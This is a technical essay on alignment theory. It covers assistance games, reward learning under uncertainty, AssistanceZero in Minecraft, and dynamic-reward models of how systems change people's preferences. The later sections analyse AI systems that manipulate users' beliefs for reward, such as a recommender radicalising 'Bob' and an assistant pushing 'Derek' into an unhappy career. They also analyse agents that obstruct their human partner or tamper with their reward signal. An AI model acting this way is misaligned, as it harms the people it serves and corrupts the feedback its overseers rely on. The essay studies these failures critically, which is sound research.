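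The essay *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an ambitious version of the two-stage method that alignment researchers once discussed. The plan was to run inverse reinforcement learning on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, recover a reward function for human values, and then train an AI system to maximise it. Assistance games were a response to some of the many problems people saw with this plan.

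### Turning two players into one

In an assistance game, the robot's best action depends on how the person behaves. Shah and colleagues therefore fix the person's policy $\pi^H(a^H|s,\theta)$, the probability of each human action given the state and the hidden reward parameter $\theta$. This makes the person part of the robot's environment and turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP whose decision-maker can't see the whole state.

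The full state is the pair $(s,\theta)$. The robot sees $s$ and the person's actions but never $\theta$. Its actions change the world with probability

$$P(s'\mid s,\theta,a^R)=\sum_{a^H}\pi^H(a^H|s,\theta)\,T(s'|s,a^H,a^R),$$

and the rewards average over the person's actions in the same way. The objective $J(\pi^R)$ is still the expected discounted sum of the shared reward, with the human actions now drawn from $\pi^H$.

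After each human action, the robot updates its belief $b(\theta)$ to a new belief $b'(\theta)$ by Bayes' rule, as in reward-rational choice but with any user model allowed. The POMDP adds a way to plan for future changes in belief:

$$V(s,b)=\max_{a^R}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)+\gamma V(s',b')\big].$$

The value of the next step depends on the updated belief $b'$. An action that earns no immediate reward can therefore be the best one if the robot will learn enough from the person's response.

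Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved a related result for the harder problem of choosing both players' policies together. They imagine a coordinator who gives the person a rule for turning $\theta$ into actions and tells the robot what to do. The coordinator's problem is also a POMDP, with one hidden state for each combination of $s$ and $\theta$, and at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. As they acknowledge, nobody can program a person to follow the coordinator's rule. Treating the person's policy as fixed avoids this problem, but the solution is then only as good as the model of the person.

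### Reward learning as a game in two phases

Two restrictions turn an assistance game into reward learning. The game must be *communicative*, which *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) defines as the person's actions having no effect on how the world changes. It must also have two phases, with the person communicating only in the first and the robot acting on the world only in the second. The robot then does best by forming a belief about the reward in the first phase and maximising expected reward in the second.

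The second phase simplifies because the person no longer reacts to anything. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ then depends on the robot's policy but not on $\theta$, so the order of averaging doesn't matter:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R_\theta(\tau)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\,R_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The robot can average all the candidate reward functions into one and maximise that. In the office-supplies game, suppose the person makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below one third, and every value of $\theta$ was equally likely at the start. A robot that sees two staples should act as though $\theta = 1/6$. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 75 on average, instead of the mixed batch worth 50.

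If the person can still answer questions or make corrections while the robot works, the trajectory also depends on $\theta$. The averaging step then fails, and a single averaged reward function is no longer enough to find the best policy.

Two-phase reward-learning problems are therefore all assistance games, but make up only a minority of them. Both methods maximise the same $J$. With the same prior and the same user model, an optimal assistant can't do worse than an optimal two-stage system, because it could ask all its questions before acting. This comparison assumes optimal solutions, and Shah told Chauhan that the paper deliberately ignores how to find them.

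Collecting more feedback along the way doesn't remove the difference between the two approaches. Shah and colleagues concluded that a fix people had often suggested to them, alternating between, say, ten steps of reward learning and ten steps of acting with separate modules for each, doesn't work. The acting module always plans as if the current reward estimate were final, so it can't plan around feedback that will arrive later. Reward modelling with continuing feedback, as Leike and colleagues proposed it, resembles this alternating scheme.

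### The value of asking later

An example shows how large the gap can be. An assistant will face one of ten equally likely situations. Each has a right action with a reward of 10 and a wrong action with a reward of −10, and a guess is right half the time. Each question reduces the reward by 1 and reveals the right action in one situation.

If the assistant must ask in advance, it can choose any number of questions $k$. The situation that arises is one it has asked about with probability $k/10$, in which case it earns 10. Otherwise it guesses and earns 0 on average. The total is

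$$-k+\frac{k}{10}\times 10+\left(1-\frac{k}{10}\right)\times 0=0.$$

If the assistant must ask its questions before it knows which situation will arise, asking about none, three or all ten of the situations is equally good. If it waits to see which situation arises, it asks one question and earns $10-1=9$.

The advantage shrinks if the assistant does the job repeatedly and remembers the answers:

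| Number of tasks | Asks about all ten in advance | Asks when a situation first arises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 40 | 45.9 |
| 20 | 190 | 191.2 |

After 20 tasks the assistant has met about 8.8 of the ten situations on average, so waiting has saved only about 1.2 questions. The advantage also disappears if one answer settles all ten situations, because an assistant that asks a single question in advance then earns 9 as well.

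For language models, the stronger argument for assistance is that labels collected beforehand cannot show what a particular user means by an ambiguous request. The argument that assistance requires fewer questions is weak here, because developers can spread the cost of annotators' labels over millions of conversations.

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot can make that, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. The robot starts cooking before it asks, and its later steps depend on her answer. A system that must finish learning before it acts can't express such a plan.

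Expecting to learn more about the reward changes what the robot should do, even while it can't ask anyone. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* analyses a game in which the assistant learns nothing about the true reward until it is revealed after some time. Until then, the assistant's best policy trades off expected reward against its ability to serve a range of possible reward functions later. Making the crust does well on both, whereas guessing a filling rules out two of the three pies.

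Shah described two further benefits to Chauhan. First, an assistant asks only about preferences that could affect its plans. A household robot that just tries to reduce its uncertainty about the reward might ask what colour to paint the house, or where the owner would like to hide if aliens landed. It would learn about the owner's preferences from the answers, but they are unlikely to affect anything it does. Second, an assistant can learn from ordinary behaviour while it helps. If it sees someone gathering ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without first watching a full demonstration.

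All of this depends on the assistant knowing how uncertain it is. If it believes its guess is right with probability $p$ once the situation has arisen, acting at once is worth $20p-10$ and asking is worth 9, so it should ask whenever $p$ is below 95%. An assistant that is 99% confident and wrong will act without asking, and so will one whose prior gave the true reward function a probability of zero. In a conversation with Filan (2021), the host of the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell traced many failures to features missing from the set of possible rewards. His example was a social network that measures how much people engage with posts but not how much they regret it. If the designer leaves regret out of the candidate rewards, the assistant has no reason to ask about it.

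### What a single reward estimate discards

RLHF usually scores each answer with a single number. If the system will learn nothing more and the aim is to maximise expected reward, the average reward is the right number. However, a reward model trained on Bradley-Terry comparisons doesn't indicate how reliable its scores are, so training can't discount the ones most likely to be wrong.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single number with a probability distribution $p(r|x,y)$ over the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. They then ask which *effective reward* $\tilde r$ to put into the standard RLHF objective with its KL penalty. To make the system cautious, they imagine an adversary who shifts the distribution towards low rewards but pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence for doing so. The worst the adversary can achieve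 is

$$\tilde r_{\text{cautious}}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

A different derivation treats high reward as evidence about which answer is best and averages over the uncertainty. It gives the same expression with both minus signs removed. This version favours uncertain answers.

Suppose a user asks for travel advice about Cambridge without saying whether they mean the one in England or Massachusetts. Answer A covers both cities briefly and is certainly worth 1. Answer B covers only the English city in depth, so it is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability. Both answers average 1. With $\beta=1$, the cautious formula lowers B's value to about −0.33, and the formula that favours uncertainty raises it to 2.33. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, then with the same evidence from annotators, the optimal policy gives A with a probability of 50% under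 the average, 79% under the cautious formula, and 21% under the one that favours uncertainty.

Several rules that developers use with *ensembles* (groups of separately trained reward models) are special cases of the cautious formula. The formula approaches the ensemble's average score as $\beta$ grows and its lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. If the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which matches an existing rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement. For other distributions, this rule can subtract too much. At $\beta=0.5$ it gives answer B an effective reward of −3, although B's lowest possible reward is −1 and the exact formula gives −0.65.

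Caution still doesn't lead the system to ask a question. If we add an answer C about Massachusetts, worth 3 when B is worth −1 and −1 when B is worth 3, then B and C have identical distributions when considered separately, and a cautious policy prefers the bland answer A to both. But an assistant that asks which city the user means can always give an answer worth 3. The assistant needs the information that a single fact decides between B and C, which a separate distribution for each answer doesn't contain. Hahami and colleagues improve how RLHF handles uncertainty about a given answer, while an assistance game also covers ways to remove that uncertainty.

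Annotators could give a clarifying question a high score, and the policy would then learn to ask it. But the score would reflect only their opinion of the question, not the better answer that follows, unless they also judged the rest of the conversation.

### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had tested assistance games only on tiny problems. The earlier work that *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) cites used fewer than 20 possible goals. Exact planning requires a probability for every possible goal, which is infeasible for realistic numbers of goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version of the construction game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

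A person and an assistant work on the same grid of $11\times10\times10$ positions. Each position holds one of ten types of block, counting air as a type. Only the person can see the goal, which is a house from a dataset of player-built houses. Either player can move, place a block or break one. A placement or removal that brings the grid closer to the goal earns both players 1 point, and a mistaken one loses them both 1. Some work, such as digging foundations, needs little knowledge of the goal, while decoration needs much more.

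Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the person and trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the assistant did not help the person at all. The training signal is very noisy because the shared reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and because even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most placements are mistakes, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but this is no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

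AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the rules and the score. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are correct, so the network in AssistanceZero has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
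- an estimate of the future reward;
- a prediction of the goal, as a probability for each type of block at each position;
- a prediction of the person's next action.

The search simulates possible futures by sampling human actions from the fourth output, and scores those futures by averaging over the goals predicted by the third. Training alternates between playing episodes with this search and updating the network. The first output learns to imitate the search's choices, the second learns from the rewards that followed, the third from the true goals, and the fourth from the simulated person's actions. An extra term stops the goal prediction from fitting the most recent houses too closely.

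The model of the person matters as much as the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes, with an experienced player assisting in half the episodes, and compared eight models with this data. Two models maximised reward, one of them trained to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted human actions poorly and built far too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes when people finished 80%. Three models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The best of them finished only 41% in ten minutes. The other three combined imitation with search, and the one trained on all the data finished 75%. Models that combined imitation with search also tended to produce the most helpful assistants, even when those assistants were tested with a different simulated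 person.

The table shows results on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation only | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
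| Imitation with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with search | Trained to predict a person building alone | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation with search | The same, then trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The first imitation-trained assistant corresponds to a code autocomplete tool, and the second to the supervised fine-tuning that precedes RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings for the second to make the comparison fair.

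They then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On a five-point scale, participants rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several praised how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

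This is good evidence that researchers can approximately solve a large assistance game and that the resulting assistant helps real people. The experiment has no RLHF baseline, so it doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF on language models. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the omission by saying that RLHF compares single responses, and that annotators could hardly judge whether one step to the left was better than one step up. The experiment also leaves out much of what makes reward learning difficult. The designers knew the exact rule for scoring a house against a goal, so the assistant only had to infer which house a person wanted. It also trained on thousands of simulated episodes in which the true goal was available afterwards.

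Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to extend the method to language models. Messages would be the actions, and written descriptions of tasks would be the hidden goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. This verdict would be the reward, so a useful clarifying question would be rewarded through the better result it led to. The assistant would therefore be trained to optimise the judge's verdict on conversations with a simulated user, and errors in the judge or the simulation would become part of the objective.

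The choice of simulated user appears to affect the quality of the resulting assistant. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares models prompted to play a user with models fine-tuned for that role. A larger fine-tuned simulator produced significantly better assistants, but a larger prompted one did not.

### Guarantees for learning to assist

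AssistanceZero isn't guaranteed to get close to the best possible result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what is achievable in a simpler game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In each round the person sees their current preference $\theta$ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference may change between rounds, as long as the sequence doesn't depend on how the game goes.

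The two players have to develop a shared code. If pressing a red button is the person's way of asking for tea, the assistant has to learn this and the person has to use the button consistently. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^{10}\times5^5$ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, the gap between the reward the players collect and a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have collected in hindsight.

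They give efficient algorithms for both players with $\alpha=1-1/e$, or about 0.63. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round, the players' average is guaranteed to approach at least 0.57. The total regret grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the regret per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls to 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. If the players share a codebook beforehand, the total regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and the regret per round falls to 0.01 after the same number of rounds.

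The figure of 0.63 comes from diminishing returns. The assistant's policy assigns one response to each human action, and for each preference the person then uses the action that leads to the highest reward. An additional action-response pair helps less when there are already good ones to choose from. Functions with this property are called *submodular*, and efficient algorithms can reach $1-1/e \approx 0.63$ of their maximum under constraints like allowing only one response per action.

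No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction with regret that grows more slowly than $T$, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit is for the worst case, and particular games can be much easier, so it doesn't conflict with the results in Minecraft. It is also about finding both players' policies. If the human's policy is known and fixed, the best response in a single round is easy to find, because the assistant only has to pick the action with the highest expected reward for each thing the person might do.

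The positive result rests on strong assumptions about both the person and the assistant. The person must follow the prescribed algorithm, which repeatedly computes a good pair of policies from past preferences and follows the human policy from that pair. The assistant must observe the true reward after every round. An app could perhaps ask for a rating each time, but the assistant would then be maximising the ratings, which again raises the problem of how ratings relate to what the person wants.

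### Whether a trained network reasons like an assistant

Rohin Shah favours assistance games as a description of how AI systems should behave, but he has an objection to relying on them. An optimal player of an assistance game keeps track of its uncertainty about what the person wants and reduces it by watching and asking. Modern AI systems come from deep learning, which searches over an enormous number of possible programs for one that scores well in training. Training constrains only what the learned program does on the training examples. Many programs behave identically on those examples, and only some of them reason as an optimal player would.

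In the example with ten situations, one program might weigh the benefit of asking against the penalty for it, while another might have learned to ask whenever it recognises one of the ten. Both score 9. In an eleventh situation, where a mistake would lower the score by 1,000, the first program asks, but the second may guess. Programs trained on the same objective in an assistance game can therefore pursue different ones.

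AssistanceZero uses explicit predictions of the person's goal in training, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that the finished assistant did equally well when they switched off its search and let the network choose actions directly. We can't tell from the assistant's score alone whether the network works out what the person wants or has learned habits that usually fit, such as removing all the blocks in a row once the person removes one.

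A defender can reply that the objection applies to every method that trains a neural network, including RLHF. Under the assistance objective, at least the best possible policy asks when it should. Shah himself told Chauhan that how developers train a system is separate from what the system does, and that ordinary human feedback could in principle produce a system that behaves like an assistant. On this view, assistance games are mainly a standard for behaviour after deployment.

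Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that building current systems as solutions to them would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He thought the methods available in 2021 couldn't track uncertainty about people's goals well enough for systems powerful enough to cause one. He found the theory more useful for showing what to work on, above all better estimates of uncertainty about what people value.

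Another reply is to build the assistant's reasoning into the system rather than hope that training produces it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this with REVOIR, a procedure built around an existing language model. The model proposes several things the user might mean and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, revises the weights and estimates how much better its response would be. REVOIR asks the question only if this improvement outweighs the burden of reading and answering it.

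The procedure also covers users who can correct a mistake afterwards. In the ten-situation example, suppose a wrong first attempt loses $w$ points instead of 10, and a correction loses 1 point and leads to the right action. Acting at once is then worth $10-\frac{1}{2}(w+1)$, which is better than asking if $w$ is below 1. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct answers to ambiguous questions, only REVOIR, of the methods they compared, needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

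They also tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the hidden preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. On the ambiguous questions, by contrast, language models using their own reasoning asked for little clarification, and GPT-5.4-mini asked for even less when set to reason for longer. This fits Shah's worry, since general training in reasoning had not taught these models when to ask. However, the models were mostly small, and stronger ones may do better.

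REVOIR partly answers the objection, because anyone can read the rule that decides between asking and acting. But the rule looks only one question ahead, and its inputs still come from a single trained language model, which proposes what the user might mean, predicts their answers and scores the results. That model can be wrong in ways that the rule can't detect.

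## When the label is given and which state of mind it records

Someone tells their AI assistant to refuse any request they make for unhealthy food. A few weeks later, they tell it to ignore that and order them a burger. An assistance game represents the person's preferences with a single fixed parameter $\theta$, so the assistant has to treat both instructions as evidence about one underlying wish. If the person has changed their mind, there may be no such wish, and each instruction, used as a label, records only what they thought when they gave it. A reward-learning method then optimises for what the person wanted at a particular time, and the designers may never have chosen that time.

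Systems can also cause such changes. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals it was designed to optimise.

### A person whose reward function can change

Carroll and colleagues model these situations as a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), which they write as $\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$. The states $S$ and actions $A$ are those of an ordinary MDP. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a *cognitive state*, meaning everything about a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome at a given time, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. The transition function

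$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

gives the probability of the next state of the world together with the person's next cognitive state, so an action can change either. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, and two cognitive states can assign different rewards to the same event.

$R_\theta$ is whatever reward function a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would infer if a person in cognitive state $\theta$ evaluated every possible event. This includes hypotheticals, such as how the person would want a system to treat them if they later changed their mind. $R_\theta$ also reflects the person's mistakes. If someone keeps clicking on misleading headlines, the method may infer that they like them. Carroll and colleagues question whether a person has one true reward function behind the ones that change with $\theta$, and argue that even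 if it exists, we shouldn't expect to recover it from feedback.

Their main example is a system that, at each step, either shows a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural cognitive state. Natural Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to showing conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to showing conspiracy theories. Each version of Bob applies these scores to the other version too, so natural Bob doesn't want to be shown conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them.

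We can only say that a system influences Bob relative to a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use a policy that always does nothing. An objective has an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for it makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have without the system. This definition is broad enough to include influence that is only a side effect of earning reward in some other way.

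### The same recommender under three objectives

The usual reinforcement-learning objective adds up rewards $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ without mentioning a cognitive state. In a DR-MDP, someone has to choose which cognitive state evaluates each step. Three natural choices are

$$\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{real-time}}&=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\\
U_{\text{initial}}&=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),\\
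U_{\text{final}}&=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).
\end{aligned}$$

*Real-time reward* evaluates each step using the person's state of mind at that step. *Initial reward* evaluates every step using their state of mind at the start, and *final reward* uses their state of mind at the end. If the person never changes, the three sums are equal.

Each choice has an advantage. Optimising real-time reward respects the person living through each moment. Initial reward ignores any later change in the person, so using it seems to remove the incentive to cause one. Final reward relies on hindsight, and people often judge better once they have seen everything.

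The table applies the three objectives to Bob over three steps, starting from his natural state.

| What the system does | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at any step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shows conspiracy theories at every step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |

None of the other six possible action sequences is best under any objective. The best policy therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist under real-time and final reward, and leaves him alone under initial reward. The columns differ only in when Bob gives his label. The system's options, their effects on Bob and both versions of his opinions are the same in each.

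Under real-time reward, natural Bob's objection counts once, as the −100 for the first exposure. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and inaction earns 20, so the objection is enough to make inaction the better choice. From three steps onwards, influenced Bob's approval outweighs his earlier objection. Under final reward, the objection doesn't count, because Bob gives his label after the system has changed him. Even with a single step, showing him a conspiracy theory earns 100 and inaction earns 10.

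We still have to make this choice if we treat Bob's mind as part of the environment, putting $\theta$ into the state and writing one reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either leaves the question open or amounts to choosing real-time reward, since the obvious way to score a step is by the cognitive state at that step. They prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any DR-MDP objective if its state includes the whole history, but someone has to choose that objective first.

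### Influence that every version of the person rejects

Bob loses 100 points once and gains 100 at every later step. Even if these numbers are right, concluding that conspiracy theories are good for him requires two assumptions. The first is that we can measure how well someone's life goes by adding up the value of its moments, and the second is that 100 points from influenced Bob are worth as much as 100 points from natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues use sums of rewards throughout, so they accept the first for the sake of analysis, but they take no position on the second. Philosophers and economists dispute both.

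Perhaps natural Bob should have objected more strongly, given how long the effects would last. Over ten steps, influence earns 800 points and inaction earns 100, so he could protect himself by rating the first exposure at −900. But influenced Bob could then raise his own rating from 100 to 112, and influence would again score higher. If both versions of Bob set their ratings strategically, each can keep outbidding the other, and the ratings no longer measure how much either version cares.

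Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers, in which influence seems welcome. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she gives the nudge a reward of −100 and inaction 10. When energised, she gives them 100 and −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but the two problems are mathematically identical, so an objective that depends only on the rewards and transitions must treat them alike.

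A further example avoids this disagreement because both versions of the person want the same thing. The system can do nothing, which puts the person in cognitive state $\theta_0$, or influence them, which puts them in $\theta_\Delta$. The rewards are:

| Cognitive state | Reward for inaction | Reward for influence |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0$ | 5 | 0 |
| $\theta_\Delta$ | 25 | 20 |

In both cognitive states, the person prefers inaction to being influenced by 5 points, but influencing them raises the next step's reward by 20. Under real-time reward, three steps of inaction from $\theta_0$ earn 15. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns the maximum, $0+20+25=45$.

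If either version of the person instead judges all three steps, inaction scores higher than the influencing policy, by 15 to 5 under $R_{\theta_0}$ and by 75 to 65 under $R_{\theta_\Delta}$. Real-time reward therefore favours a policy that the person rates below inaction both before and after the influence. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect this shared judgement.

Final reward also fails here, but differently. Its best policy earns $25+25+20=70$ by doing nothing for two steps and then influencing the person at the last step, just before they give the label. The best policy under initial reward is the one that both versions of the person want.

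The influenced ratings are the original ones with 20 added, as might happen if the person were in a better mood. Whether a learned reward includes those 20 points depends on the type of label. Star ratings can record them directly, but comparisons between two actions at the same step can't, because they reveal only the 5-point gap, which is the same in both cognitive states. A reward model trained on such comparisons may still give higher scores in one cognitive state than the other, and a policy that maximises the sum of those scores could then influence people to gain points that no label supports.

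### Reward lock-in and the unhappy poet

Initial reward gave the better answer for Bob, and researchers have proposed similar objectives as a safeguard. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) analyses agents that shortcut their reward signal and describes changes to the objective that remove the incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues match one algorithm from this work to initial reward. If everything is scored by the person's starting views, the system gains nothing by making the person easier to please, but it may still influence them for other reasons.

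Bob fared well because he gave his labels in his natural state. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when he gave them, the best policy would keep showing him conspiracy theories. Suppose he later stopped being one by chance and wanted the system to stop. The initial reward function would still assign 100 points to showing him another conspiracy theory and −100 to inaction, so the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Relearning the reward periodically may not help, because Bob will give the same labels as long as the system keeps him in the same state.

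If a therapy chatbot learns what a client wants while the client endorses an unhealthy way of thinking, it may encourage that thinking without anyone noticing, even though the client would eventually have questioned it.

In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, lock-in leads a robot to get in its partner's way. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, and completing it scores 25 points. The human player also gets $\theta$ points for delivering an onion and $1-\theta$ for delivering a plate, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. Suppose $\theta=0$ at the start, so the player enjoys only plates. Putting one onion in a pot raises $\theta$ to ½, after which the player may start carrying onions. A robot optimising the initial reward function blocks the player from the onions, even when using one would raise the score, because carrying onions would take time the player could spend on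 plates. Under real-time or final reward, the robot would block the plates until the player learned to enjoy onions, since each dish then earns up to 3 bonus points instead of 1.

A system that maximises initial reward can also lead people to abandon the views it uses to score outcomes. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

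The best policy under Derek's initial reward function makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to remain one. Once he is an unhappy poet, he gives each further step −10 points in real time, which adds up to −1,000 after 100 steps. The best policy would be the same if he gave each step any lower score, so optimising initial reward can be arbitrarily bad as measured by real-time reward. The assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, but it can't fulfil his ambition without causing it.

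The best policy under real-time reward would leave Derek alone. Under final reward, the best policy encourages him at every step except the last, so that his old ambition has returned by the time he judges the whole experience.

One possible fix is for the system to replan at every step, using the person's current reward function for everything that follows. The assistant would then stop encouraging Derek once he was unhappy. But it would still encourage him to become a poet in the first place, and a recommender built this way would still show Bob conspiracy theories once he had been influenced.

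### How a reward model inherits a cognitive state

Designers of real systems usually maximise the sum of a learned reward model $\hat R(s,a,s')$, without writing $\theta$ into the objective. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under three assumptions, this reward model equals $R_\theta$ for whichever cognitive state the person was in when giving feedback, so reinforcement learning implicitly maximises the corresponding DR-MDP objective. They give an informal proof covering three cases.

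When a person evaluates each step as it happens, the label for step $t$ comes from their cognitive state at that step, $\theta_t$. The reward model therefore learns $R_{\theta_t}$, and maximising its sum means maximising real-time reward. These labels contain no information about how a person in one cognitive state would judge events that happen when they are in another. For example, if Bob rates only what he is currently seeing, his labels don't include natural Bob's opinion of showing conspiracy theories to influenced Bob. A developer who later decides to use initial reward would need different labels.

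In another case, a single cognitive state evaluates a whole trajectory, and which state it is depends on the trajectory. Training maximises final reward if it is the person's last state, $\theta_H$, and initial reward if it is their first, $\theta_0$. The match with final reward is closer when the reward model scores a complete conversation than when it scores a single step, because the reward for an early step depends on the person's last state, which can't be determined from that step alone.

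In the remaining case, feedback comes from one fixed cognitive state that does not depend on the trajectory and may never occur in it. Training then maximises reward as judged from that state. This objective is one of five further objectives Carroll and colleagues compare.

The argument assumes that the state $s$ reveals the cognitive state of whoever gives the feedback. This may be nearly true for a recommender system, because a user's viewing history reveals a lot about their current tastes. If Bob's history shows whether he has become a conspiracy theorist, one reward model can learn both sets of ratings and apply the right one.

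If the history doesn't show this, the reward model has to average the ratings of natural users like Bob and influenced ones. Suppose each group supplies half the ratings and rates both actions equally often. The average is then $\frac{1}{2}(-100+100)=0$ for conspiracy theories and $\frac{1}{2}(10-100)=-45$ for inaction. A policy that maximises these averages shows conspiracy theories to everyone, at any horizon. The same happens whenever influenced users supply more than about 35% of the ratings, and the policy then creates more influenced users for the next round of training.

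Feedback usually comes from many people, so the argument also assumes *shared dynamics*, meaning that people in the same cognitive state respond to the same action in the same way. Without this assumption, the system may be unable to predict the effects of its actions. Suppose conspiracy theories convert only half of users, and the system can't identify that half beforehand. Over three steps, it could try one conspiracy theory on everyone and continue only with those it converts. Under real-time reward, this yields 100 points for each convert and −80 for each other user, an average of 10 per user. Inaction yields 30 per user, so the best policy is to leave everyone alone. If the system could identify the susceptible users in advance, the best policy would be to convert them.

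Finally, the *coverage* assumption requires training to include enough of the starting states and cognitive states that people bring to the finished system. If the training data contain no conspiracy theorists, for example, the reward model's scores for them are extrapolated from data about other people.

When the assumptions fail, Carroll and colleagues expect the reward model to mix the judgements of different people in different cognitive states, as in the averaging example. We can still describe this mixture as the reward function of a single cognitive state, but perhaps one that no real person could be in. Maximising it can create influence incentives for the same reasons that maximising initial reward does, unless it happens to balance the judgements in the right way. Carroll and colleagues therefore regard their matches between real methods and objectives as favourable interpretations.

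### Matching real methods to the objectives

The table gives the objective that Carroll and colleagues consider most similar to each method. For the chatbots, they assume that training maximises reward over a whole conversation.

| Method | Who gives the feedback, and when | Most similar objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement | The user, by clicking at each step | Real-time reward |
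| TAMER | A trainer who watches the agent act | Real-time reward |
| Chatbot with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for every reply | The user, during the conversation | Real-time reward |
| Chatbot with one rating for the whole conversation | The user, at the end | Final reward |
| RLHF from comparisons of complete trajectories | An annotator, after watching both | Final reward |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A demonstrator, before the system acts | Initial reward |
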